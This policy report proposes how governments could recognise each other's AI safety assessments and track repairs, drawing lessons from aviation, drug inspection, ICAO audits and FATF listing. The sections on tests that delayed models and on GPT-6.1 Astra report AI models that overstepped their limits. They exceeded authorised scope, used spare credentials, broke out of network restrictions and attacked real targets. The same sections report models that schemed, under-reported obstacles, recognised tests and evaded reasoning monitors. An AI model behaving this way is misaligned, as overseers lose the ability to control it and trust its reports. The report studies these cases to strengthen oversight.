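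A government could reasonably accept another country's assessment as evidence that a developer keeps records and follows up on problems, which would shorten a later visit. The government would still need separate evidence about the models' dangerous abilities, the security of their weights and the monitoring of agents.

### Security products and the limits of judgement

Countries have long accepted one another's security evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international standard for products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and about thirty countries recognise it. Seven assurance levels indicate how thorough the examination was.

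Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the limit to level 2, except for products evaluated against a shared profile, which sets out common requirements and tests for one type of product. Deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgement, and members could not be confident that laboratories in different countries would judge the same product in the same way. Manufacturers could also write their own security claims, so two firewalls certified at the same level might have passed quite different tests.

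A high level could also mislead buyers. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, and the next year the Blaster worm spread through computers that ran it. The evaluation had assumed that users would be well managed and not hostile, which isn't true on the internet.

An AI agreement would probably meet the same difficulty. Another country can easily accept the result of looking up 300 random sessions in a monitoring log. It has much less reason to accept a foreign assessor's opinion that a company's safety culture is sound, although that opinion may matter more. A smaller European group did recognise Common Criteria certificates above level 4 for products such as smart cards, where its members had worked closely together on methods. A few governments that trust one another could likewise start by recognising more of each other's findings than a worldwide scheme would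 allow.

### Drug factories

American and European regulators used to inspect many of the same drug factories. They agreed in 1998 to work towards recognising each other's inspections, but the arrangement never came fully into effect. A revised agreement in 2017 succeeded because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluated each EU country's inspectorate separately. Its staff reviewed laws and inspection reports, and observed European auditors' audits of national inspectorates. The FDA recognised eight countries that November and all 28 countries then in the EU by July 2019.

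The agreement is fairly narrow. It covers whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, and it initially left out vaccines for people and medicines made from blood plasma. Either side may still inspect a factory itself, and each regulator still decides for itself whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell. Similarly, a government could accept a foreign report on how an AI developer protects its model weights and still make its own decision about the model.

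Two experienced regulators, with legal powers and similar rules, needed 21 years after their first agreement to extend recognition to every member state. AI assessors lack these advantages, so governments should expect to recognise individual tests well before they recognise whole systems of oversight.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators had decades of experience recognizing one another's certifications when the practice failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, and its European counterpart, EASA, accepted the certification that month after a limited review of its own. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

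The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators later concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. By relying on the FAA, EASA had therefore also relied on Boeing.

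If an American institute approves an AI model, British officials might not be able to tell from the approval whether the institute tested the model itself or relied on the developer's results. A certificate meant for use abroad should therefore state who produced each piece of evidence, and the developer should have to report later changes to every government that relies on it. The accepting government also needs a few experts who can examine anything new or unusual for themselves. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency grounded the aircraft a day before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did. It then carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

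### Whether government testers get the same results

The closest AI has to a group of testers that recognise one another's results is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They compare and improve methods but have not agreed to accept one another's results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint tests.

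In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public question sets. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores (AISI stands for AI Safety Institute):

| Institute | School maths, % correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
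| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before corrections) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in maths came from differences in how the software extracted the model's answers and how much room the model had to reason. The institutes found this only after sharing code and logs. The gap in reading came from different instructions, not an error. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving their instructions, while the other two used basic ones. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore.

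These were easy tests of a model anyone could download. Frontier assessments leave testers many more choices, so their results may well differ more. A recognition agreement would have to specify the instructions, settings and scoring method, or require testers to report a range of results.

The second joint test, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents. In one part, Singapore gave agents tasks involving fraud and sensitive information in nine languages, and two other AI models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the AI judges disagreed with human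 reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. Two institutes could therefore reach different verdicts on the same test if one used human graders and the other used AI.

In the other part, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two models, called E and F, through hacking exercises while varying the settings. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the choice of exercise affected success much more than most settings did. More randomness in the output made Model E perform worse but not Model F. UK AISI's online summary swaps the two models. The error did no harm here, but a government relying on a foreign result should ask for the full report and the underlying data.

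The later tests reveal less about whether institutes working separately would agree, because the institutes divided up the work. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models, and there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three tests. It is unclear from the records whether the two countries chose this. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, but the leading institute ran and scored them. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya would have good reason to do its own checks before accepting another country's assessment of a model that Kenyans will use in Kiswahili.

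The United States helped lead the first test but is not among the listed participants in the other two. It remains in the network, and NIST (2026), the agency that houses the US testing body, says that body will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Most leading frontier developers are American, so recognition without the United States would leave out many of the assessments that other countries most want.

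Members agree on some basics, including clear objectives, estimates of uncertainty and enough detail for others to repeat a test, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers existing tests that software can grade. It omits tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. A frontier safety standard would need most of what it omits. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

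### Shared specifications and overlapping rules

Industry is working on the same problem through the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June 2026 with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the initial members. Appia plans to turn international standards into open specifications, with one layer for requirements and another for how to assess them. Companies could pass evidence along the supply chain. For instance, if a cloud provider proves once that it protects stored model weights, every developer that rents its computers could reuse that proof.

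OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that this would help institutions in different countries trust each other's work. It might, but at its launch Appia had announced plans, not finished specifications. Reusing evidence also spreads mistakes, since one bad assessment of a cloud provider would affect every developer that relied on it. Each piece of evidence would need an expiry date and a precise description of the system it covers.

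Governments' rules already overlap a good deal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks from the United States, the EU and industry up to June 2026. Four requirements appear in all nine: a developer must have a safety framework, publish it at least in part, assess its models' risks and reduce those risks. An assessor could gather much of the evidence that a developer meets them once and use it in several jurisdictions.

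The verdicts would be harder to transfer because the rules differ in scope. The EU's strictest requirements start at 10²⁵ training operations, while California's law applies above 10²⁶ and only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to CSIS, Epoch AI counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds in May 2026, and three above the higher one. The EU also requires developers to consider risks such as large-scale manipulation, which the American state rules leave out. An EU assessment could therefore cover most of what an American state needs on cyberattacks and biological weapons, but an American assessment would not cover everything the EU requires. Several American states are stricter on incident reporting, however. They give developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent threat to life, whereas the shortest deadline in the EU's code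 of practice is two days.

CSIS found that jurisdictions don't agree on whether an outsider must assess the model. The EU's code requires outside assessment but allows exceptions, for example if a developer can't find a suitable evaluator. Illinois requires it, while California only makes developers disclose whether they used an outside assessor. Some places may therefore have no outside assessment for another government to recognise.

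### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes recognising each country's whole system of oversight. National regulators would license frontier developers, large training runs and large data centres. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, checking whether each had adopted the rules and could enforce them. The UN's aviation agency similarly audits how states supervise their airlines.

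Certified countries would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade rules a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an uncertified one would then risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would no longer depend on countries volunteering to punish offenders.

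The proposal handles secrecy well, because foreign inspectors would examine the regulator and not the developer's code. A small country without its own experts could ask the organization to monitor its companies. But the proposal depends on binding national law, so it can't simply be applied to voluntary standards. A government that doesn't regulate frontier developers would have little to certify. The proposal also relies heavily on the home regulator, which is where the 737 MAX process failed. That regulator may want its own country's companies to pass.

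Trager and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation, and that if one important country left, others could follow. The split between the United States and China makes a single worldwide system unlikely for now. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement in July to create a Chinese-led AI cooperation organization. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* suggests that process standards, such as incident response plans, are better suited to cooperation between the two powers than safety thresholds, which depend on how much risk each will accept.

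A few governments could begin a voluntary arrangement by reviewing one another's testing institutes. They would publish which kinds of assessment each institute could do well, and accept only those kinds from it.

### Shopping for a lenient assessor

When several countries accept each other's assessments, a developer can look for the most lenient assessor. The same risk exists for medical devices in the EU, where a manufacturer can go to an approved certifier in any member country and the certificate is valid in all of them. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with dangerous design flaws and found a certifier willing to approve it. The EU then began sending experts from the Commission and other member states to help national authorities review certifiers.

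A developer can benefit from shopping around for an assessor even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing a serious problem, independently of the others. A developer with such a problem that hires one assessor has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it can hire three and show only the best report, the chance rises to 66%, and with five to 83%. Developers should therefore have to register each assessment before it starts and disclose the outcome, even if they end the assessment early. The institutes' first joint test led to a similar suggestion, that testers register their methods in advance.

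A scheme could also choose the assessor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their pollution readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors whom factories had chosen and paid to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The researchers introduced the three changes together, so it is hard to know which mattered most, but an AI scheme could adopt them all.

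Assessors could be compared by giving them all the same simulated company records with, say, 20 hidden breaches. Accreditation bodies already expect laboratories to take part in similar exercises with identical samples. An assessor who found 6 breaches when others found 17 would have to explain why before other countries accepted its certificates. This would reveal more than comparing how often assessors record findings in real assessments, because there are so few frontier developers that an assessor with few findings might just have had careful clients.

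Trager and colleagues describe a rule from export control that would also help. Under a "no undercut" policy, countries coordinate so that a buyer refused by one can't buy from another. Similarly, recognised assessors could agree not to take on a developer that had failed or abandoned an assessment elsewhere until they had spoken to the previous assessor. The developer would have to consent to that conversation in advance, since its confidentiality agreement would otherwise probably forbid it.

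## Tracking whether problems are fixed

Most assessments end with a list of findings, and someone then has to track each problem until it is fixed. This can take longer than the assessment itself. It also requires rules that both sides accept in advance, because a developer that welcomed the assessors may be less willing to make the changes they ask for.

### The life of a finding

In a hypothetical example, a standard forbids a developer's AI agents to use any login that their task doesn't cover. The assessor gives the agents 200 tasks and leaves a spare password where they are likely to find it. The agents, which run on the developer's current model, M1, use the password in 12 of the tasks. The assessor records a finding on 2 March.

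The assessor rates a fault's severity by how much harm it could do and how easily that harm could happen, not by how hard the fault is to repair. This finding is severe because an agent with the wrong login could copy a model's weights or delete the record of its own actions. The scheme should define the severity levels before any visit, or assessors and developers will negotiate every rating.

If a finding is severe, the company adopts an interim safeguard within two days, before the permanent repair is ready, and requires a staff member to approve every new login by an agent. This slows everyone down, which gives the company a good reason to finish the repair.

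By 16 March the company has found two causes. Its training rewarded agents for finishing tasks, regardless of how they got access. The company also had no test for this behaviour before release, so nobody noticed the fault. If the company had stopped at the first cause, it might have retrained M1 and then made a similar mistake with the next model.

Under the corrective action plan, the company will address both causes by changing the training and adding a login test that blocks the release of any model that fails it. The plan makes one manager responsible for each action, sets a deadline of 1 June and lists the evidence the company will supply. The assessor reviews the plan before the work starts, because a bad plan may not fix the problem even if the company carries it out fully.

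On 10 May the company replaces M1 with a new model, M2, and nobody uses M1 any more. The finding should attach to the company's process for training and releasing models, and the assessor should retest it on M2. The company could argue that the finding lapsed with M1, but frontier developers release new models every few months, and if each release closed the open findings, they would rarely have to prove that they had fixed anything.

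The assessor returns on 8 June with new tasks, since the company could have trained M2 on the old ones. M1 had failed 6% of its tasks. If M2 were just as bad, it would have only a 5% chance of passing 50 tasks in a row, so 50 would be enough to show that the failure rate had fallen. But if it had fallen only to 2%, M2 would still have a 36% chance of passing all 50. The assessor therefore uses 300 tasks, and M2 passes them all. A test of that size would very probably reveal even a 1% failure rate, provided that M2 doesn't recognise the test and behave better than usual.

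The release records show that in late May the company gave its staff a smaller model without running the login test. The assessor keeps the finding open, marks it as overdue and reports it to the board. The interim safeguard stays in place. On 30 June the assessor submits a deliberately faulty model for release. The company's software blocks it, and the assessor closes the finding.

### Who may close it

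A developer can ask the assessor to close a finding, but the assessor should decide whether to do so. The people making the repair are often also waiting to release the model. If they misunderstood the cause of the problem, they will probably misjudge the repair as well.

Outsiders currently have little say in whether problems are fixed. The White House accord leaves repairs to the company's internal team and a committee of its board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. When an incident occurs, OpenAI's plan is for its response teams to look for the root cause and contain the problem, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. These are sensible ways to make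 repairs, but they don't give anyone outside the company a reason to believe that a repair worked.

An assessor who approved a company's plan to fix a problem has a conflict of interest, because they may not want to admit that the plan failed. So a second assessor should review any decision to close a severe finding. For minor findings, such as an out-of-date manual, documents sent over a secure link are probably enough, because there are too few assessors to revisit a company for each one.

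A board may decide not to fix a problem, perhaps because the repair would cost too much. It should then have to record the problem as an accepted risk and give its reasons, and the finding should stay on the list. If the developer instead misses its deadline, the matter should go to the board, then to whoever runs the scheme, and eventually to the public, as can happen under the PCAOB's 12-month rule for audit firms.

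### How ICAO follows up its audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has one of the most developed systems for following up on audit findings. Its auditors check whether a country has the laws, staff and routines to supervise its airlines, airports and air traffic control. They don't audit the airlines themselves, so a good result doesn't certify that any particular airline is safe.

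The auditors work through several hundred protocol questions in eight areas, such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and air navigation. One question might concern whether the aviation authority has enough qualified inspectors, and the auditor would examine its staffing plans and training records. Auditors mark each question as satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The state's effective implementation score is

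EI = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100%

Each question marked unsatisfactory produces a finding. The state submits a corrective action plan with actions and dates, and ICAO reviews whether the plan would solve the problem. The state then reports its progress online. When it has fixed enough problems, ICAO can send a Coordinated Validation Mission, a return visit to collect evidence of the fixes. ICAO changes the score only when it accepts the evidence, so a state can't raise its own score by declaring that it has finished.

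ICAO handles the most dangerous problems separately. It raises a Significant Safety Concern when a state lets someone use a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements and the result is an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, an authority might let an airline fly abroad without checking that it can operate safely. The state has to act much faster than on an ordinary finding, and ICAO alerts other states.

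### Nigeria's return visit

ICAO audited Nigeria in August and September 2023 and gave it a score of 70.12%. Sumaina (2026), in *Aviation Safety Oversight*, describes what the Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority (NCAA) did next. The NCAA analysed the causes of the problems and wrote corrective action plans, which ICAO accepted. It bought software for licensing staff and collecting safety data, sent more than 100 inspectors for training in Italy and Dubai, and put the country's international airports through a five-stage certification process.

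An ICAO regional team also visited before the validation mission. Its leader called the visit an assistance mission, not an audit, and asked participants to be open, according to NCAA's *Nigeria Steps Up Aviation Safety as ICAO WACAF ROST Arrives*. People are more likely to admit a problem to someone who isn't scoring them. An AI scheme could offer similar help, as long as the helpers did not later assess the fixes.

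The validation mission took place from 15 to 22 April 2026, with part of the team working remotely, as its leader explained in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Nigeria scored 91.45% at the end of the visit, compared with a global average that allAfrica gives as 70.4%. The score was provisional because ICAO's audit section still had to validate the findings, as Premium Times' *Nigeria improves in aviation safety rating to 91.4% after ICAO audit* (2026) notes. By November, Nigerian officials were giving the score as 91.30%. The largest reported improvement was in airports and ground aids, where the score rose from about 57.6% to 95.16%, according to Nigerian Tribune's *NCAA fortifies aerodrome certification oversight, trains inspectors*.

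The visit that raised Nigeria's score by about 21 percentage points also led ICAO to issue a Significant Safety Concern, the most serious kind of finding. Omobola (2026), in *Keyamo pushes for 99% ICAO safety rating, tasks NAMA, NCAA*, reports that Nigeria's aviation minister, Festus Keyamo, praised the country's airspace agency for its part in closing the concern in good time. His published remarks don't identify the problem or how long it lasted. It probably involved air navigation, since he was thanking the airspace agency. He also wanted the agency to deal with outstanding protocol questions in that area.

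Air traffic controllers were less satisfied than the minister. In Omobola's *US, Italy disruptions expose urgency of Nigeria’s air navigation upgrade*, the president of their association, Edino Amos, says communication and surveillance equipment did not improve significantly in 2026. The government had announced approvals and purchases, but these had not yet changed the equipment controllers used. This is consistent with the score, because ICAO mostly assesses how well a state supervises aviation, and a state can supervise well while its radar gets old. An AI developer could likewise have excellent procedures for handling alerts but poor software for generating them.

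### What a rising score can hide

Suppose an AI standard has 100 applicable requirements and a developer meets 70 of them. Of the 30 findings, 29 concern minor problems such as late training records. The other is that an agent could copy the developer's model weights without anyone noticing. Over the next year, the developer fixes 21 of the minor problems but not the dangerous one.

| | First assessment | One year later |
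|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 70 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| Score | 70% | 91% |
| Score if the severe finding counts as much as 50 minor ones | 47% | 61% |
| Severe findings open | 1 | 1 |

Giving the severe finding more weight lowers both scores, but the company still appears to be making good progress. No choice of weights would prevent this, because every minor repair raises the total. A developer that wants to impress its customers would start with the problems that are easiest to fix.

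The score can also rise without any repairs. If the company persuades the assessor that 10 of its original 30 failures concern requirements that don't apply to it, its score goes from 70 out of 100 to 70 out of 90, or 78%. The assessor should therefore have to explain why each excluded requirement doesn't apply.

A better rule is to report overdue severe findings separately rather than average them into a score. A result might then read, "91 of 100 requirements met; one severe finding open, 75 days overdue." The count of overdue days should start from the original deadline, so that an extension doesn't make a late fix look on time. A developer with an overdue severe finding should not be able to say that it meets the standard, however high its percentage. ICAO follows much the same logic in treating Significant Safety Concerns separately.

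### Tests that delayed or changed a model

AI developers have already held back or altered models because of safety tests. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside AI safety assessor, had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic said it had since fixed a bug in that version, and it released a later one.

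OpenAI postponed its open-weight model indefinitely in July 2025 to run more safety checks, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. The delay was more a precaution than a repair, since OpenAI did not announce a failed test. Altman explained that the company could not take the model back once it was out. Developers therefore have to finish any corrective action plan for an open-weight model before release. OpenAI released the model that August.

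OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattack capability. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. It later reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

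OpenAI also tested Astra for the fault behind the Hugging Face break-in. The test measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that Astra never did. Testing a new model for a fault found in an earlier one is the right way to follow up such a finding. But the UK AI Security Institute then ran a different test, and reported on 28 September that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of those models.

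Both results can be true because the tests put the models in different situations. Together they suggest that OpenAI had fixed the behaviour its own test measured but had not fully fixed the tendency behind it. An assessor who had only repeated OpenAI's test would have recorded the problem as resolved.

Some repairs are much easier to confirm. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models, which served as an interim safeguard, and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models now constantly try to break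 out of the new system. An on-site assessor could check this repair fairly directly by inspecting the network and trying to reach the internet from inside it.

Assessors have also had to fix problems of their own. On 28 July the security team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that agents under test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 1 October the institute published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why the model had behaved this way. Developers could reasonably be asked for the same kind of public record.

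### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a developer stopping a release over test results is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

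The model had improved in another way, becoming less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. A repair that kept the model within scope might therefore make it give up more easily, and commercial pressure could later push the company to reverse the repair. This is another reason to retest each successor.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and continue training the same underlying model for later versions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, nearly two months after the company scrapped GPT-6.1.

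The public evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem is mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. On this evidence, a strict assessor would probably keep the finding about honest reporting open.

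An outsider with only the released model could measure how often GPT-6.2 exceeds its authority, but couldn't tell how much that had changed without access to GPT-6.1 as well. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 rather than with GPT-6.1, the version that failed. Outside groups, including the British institute, tested GPT-6.2 for biological and cyber capabilities, but those tests don't show whether it stays within its instructions. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading some monitoring of its reasoning, so a clean result would be weaker evidence than it was for earlier models.

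With OpenAI's cooperation, an assessor could probably confirm much of the repair. OpenAI has previously given outside testers versions of its models with and without safeguards, and let some of them read the models' reasoning. The assessor would also need GPT-6.1 itself, the tests it failed and the pass mark. They could then run GPT-6.1 and its successor on those tests and on new ones, and check the training records to see whether OpenAI had dealt with the cause of the failures. Developers should therefore have to keep any model they withhold for safety reasons, along with the tests it failed, until an assessor has compared it with its successor.

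## Publicly naming developers that fall short

When a developer misses the deadline for a repair and its board does nothing, whoever runs the scheme can publish the developer's name. Publication carries no penalty of its own, so it works only if readers then treat the developer differently. Customers could switch to a competitor, investors could press for new management, and staff could leave. Insurers could charge more to cover the developer against lawsuits, and governments could hesitate to sign contracts with it.

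Publicly naming a developer puts pressure on it only if people hear about the finding, believe it, think it matters to them and can act on it. Suppose a developer sells $5 billion a year to businesses. Customers who account for 20% of those sales hear about a finding and believe it, a quarter of them think it affects them, and a tenth of that quarter can change supplier within the year. The developer then loses 0.5% of its sales, or $25 million. Avoiding that loss is a good reason to make a $5 million repair, but a poor reason to delay a major release if the delay costs $100 million.

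The share of customers who can switch to a safer developer may be small in AI. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, the highest grade was a C+. Customers of xAI, which got an F, can move to a safer company, but those dissatisfied with the top company cannot.

The other audiences may not put much pressure on the developer either. An investor may believe the finding and still expect the company to grow, and a government that relies on the developer's models for cyberdefence may not want to weaken the company. Staff are probably the most likely to react, since AI researchers can easily find other work, but many will already have known about the problem.

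### How FATF lists a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, has the longest record of enforcing voluntary rules by publicly naming those who fall short. FATF writes recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. It has 40 members, and nine regional bodies apply the same recommendations across most of the rest of the world. No treaty obliges countries to follow them, and FATF can't fine anyone.

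FATF checks each country through a mutual evaluation, a review by experts from other countries. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the procedure. The team usually has five members, including specialists in law, finance and law enforcement. The country sends documents in advance, and the team then spends about ten working days there. At least 27 more weeks pass before the plenary, FATF's decision-making meeting, discusses the report. During that time the country can comment on the draft and meet the team to settle disagreements, but the plenary decides the final wording.

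The evaluators rate how well the country's laws match FATF's 40 recommendations, and how well its system works in practice, measured against 11 outcomes. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* lists the results that lead to further review, such as a rating of "partially compliant" or "non-compliant" on 20 or more recommendations, or a low rating on six or more outcomes. FATF also reviews countries that stay out of its regional bodies or don't let it publish their evaluation promptly, so a country can't avoid review by refusing to cooperate.

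A country with poor results normally has a one-year observation period to improve before FATF can name it. If it makes too little progress, a regional group of member countries draws up an action plan with it, and its government commits at a high political level to carrying out the plan by agreed dates. FATF then adds the country to its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. The group meets the country three times a year, and the country can dispute the group's analysis in person before each plenary.

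The black list is for countries with more serious problems. FATF asks governments to make their banks check transactions with these countries more carefully and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. After the October 2026 plenary, the black list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

To leave the grey list, a country must complete all or nearly all of its action plan. Experts then visit to confirm that the reforms are under way and likely to last. If the visit goes well, the plenary decides by consensus whether to remove the country, as a chart from FATF (2025) shows. Côte d'Ivoire completed the process in two years. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), FATF listed it in October 2024 and decided in June 2026 that it had substantially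 completed its plan. Experts then visited, and FATF removed it on 30 October.

### What a listing costs

The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks enforce FATF's recommendations by moving money away from listed countries, which makes noncompliance expensive. Morse expects this to work when the assessor is credible and the countries compete for investment. Lagarda and Verastegui add that the formal listing matters even when everyone expected it, because many banks rate countries by risk in automated systems, which they typically update only when FATF publishes its decision.

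Researchers disagree about how much grey-listing affects capital flows. The largest estimate comes from Kida and Paetzold's International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing ones. Because investment also depends on factors such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, they used a statistical method called lasso to select which factors to control for. They estimated that foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP and purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%. They estimated each type of flow separately, so the parts don't add up to the total. Inflows dropped sharply around the listing and then partly recovered.

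Lagarda and Verastegui found a much smaller effect in 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. Inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, between a sixth and a third of the IMF estimate. A second method, comparing flows just before and after FATF's announcement, gave a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. Their estimates are smaller partly because they wanted to isolate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already learned during the evaluation. Their data also cover only formal channels, and some of the money may have moved to cryptocurrencies or informal transfers.

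Other studies found weaker effects. Kida and Paetzold summarize two of them. One, which covered 38 tax havens, found little systematic effect on bank flows. The other found 7–10% fewer payments into listed countries but no consistent change in payments out. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets punish listed countries at all. In a later version, they found no statistically significant link between listing and four kinds of financial flow, including bank lending and foreign direct investment. They suggest that banks pay less attention to FATF than people assume, because banks have to consult many competing lists and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients.

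Countries do respond to being listed, however. Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. By October 2024, FATF had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions and removed 85 of them after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN. Some of the 85 might have reformed anyway. Still, the evidence that naming changes laws seems stronger than the evidence on how much it affects financial flows. Case-Ruchala and Nance argue that governments change their laws because they believe a listing will hurt them, whether or not it actually would.

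An AI developer might also act on the belief that being named will hurt its business, but probably not for long. It can watch its own sales and would soon notice if naming had made no difference, whereas a finance minister can't easily tell whether investment fell because FATF named the country or because of interest rates.

Banks also have legal duties to assess their risks, which give them a reason to read FATF's lists. The National Law Review explains, however, that grey-listing does not by itself require American banks to apply stricter checks to every customer connected to the country. Companies that buy AI models mostly have no comparable duty. The organizers of an AI scheme could partly make up for this by persuading a few large customers and insurers to commit to checking the scheme's list before they sign or renew a contract. The organizers should also publish the list in a form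 that purchasing software can read, so that changes reach buyers who don't follow AI news.

### Uneven treatment and cosmetic reforms

Critics complain that FATF lists mainly poor countries. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. FATF removed four in October, and all of the remaining 18 except Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are developing countries. The United States has never been on the list, although in 2016 FATF gave it the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies. Poor ratings on three of six specific recommendations lead to a review, but company ownership is not among the six, and the United States had poor ratings on only two of them. Its absence from the list is therefore consistent with the thresholds, but a country with few trained investigators is much more likely to reach them. In the least developed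 countries, evaluators gave low effectiveness ratings to 84% of the outcomes they assessed, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

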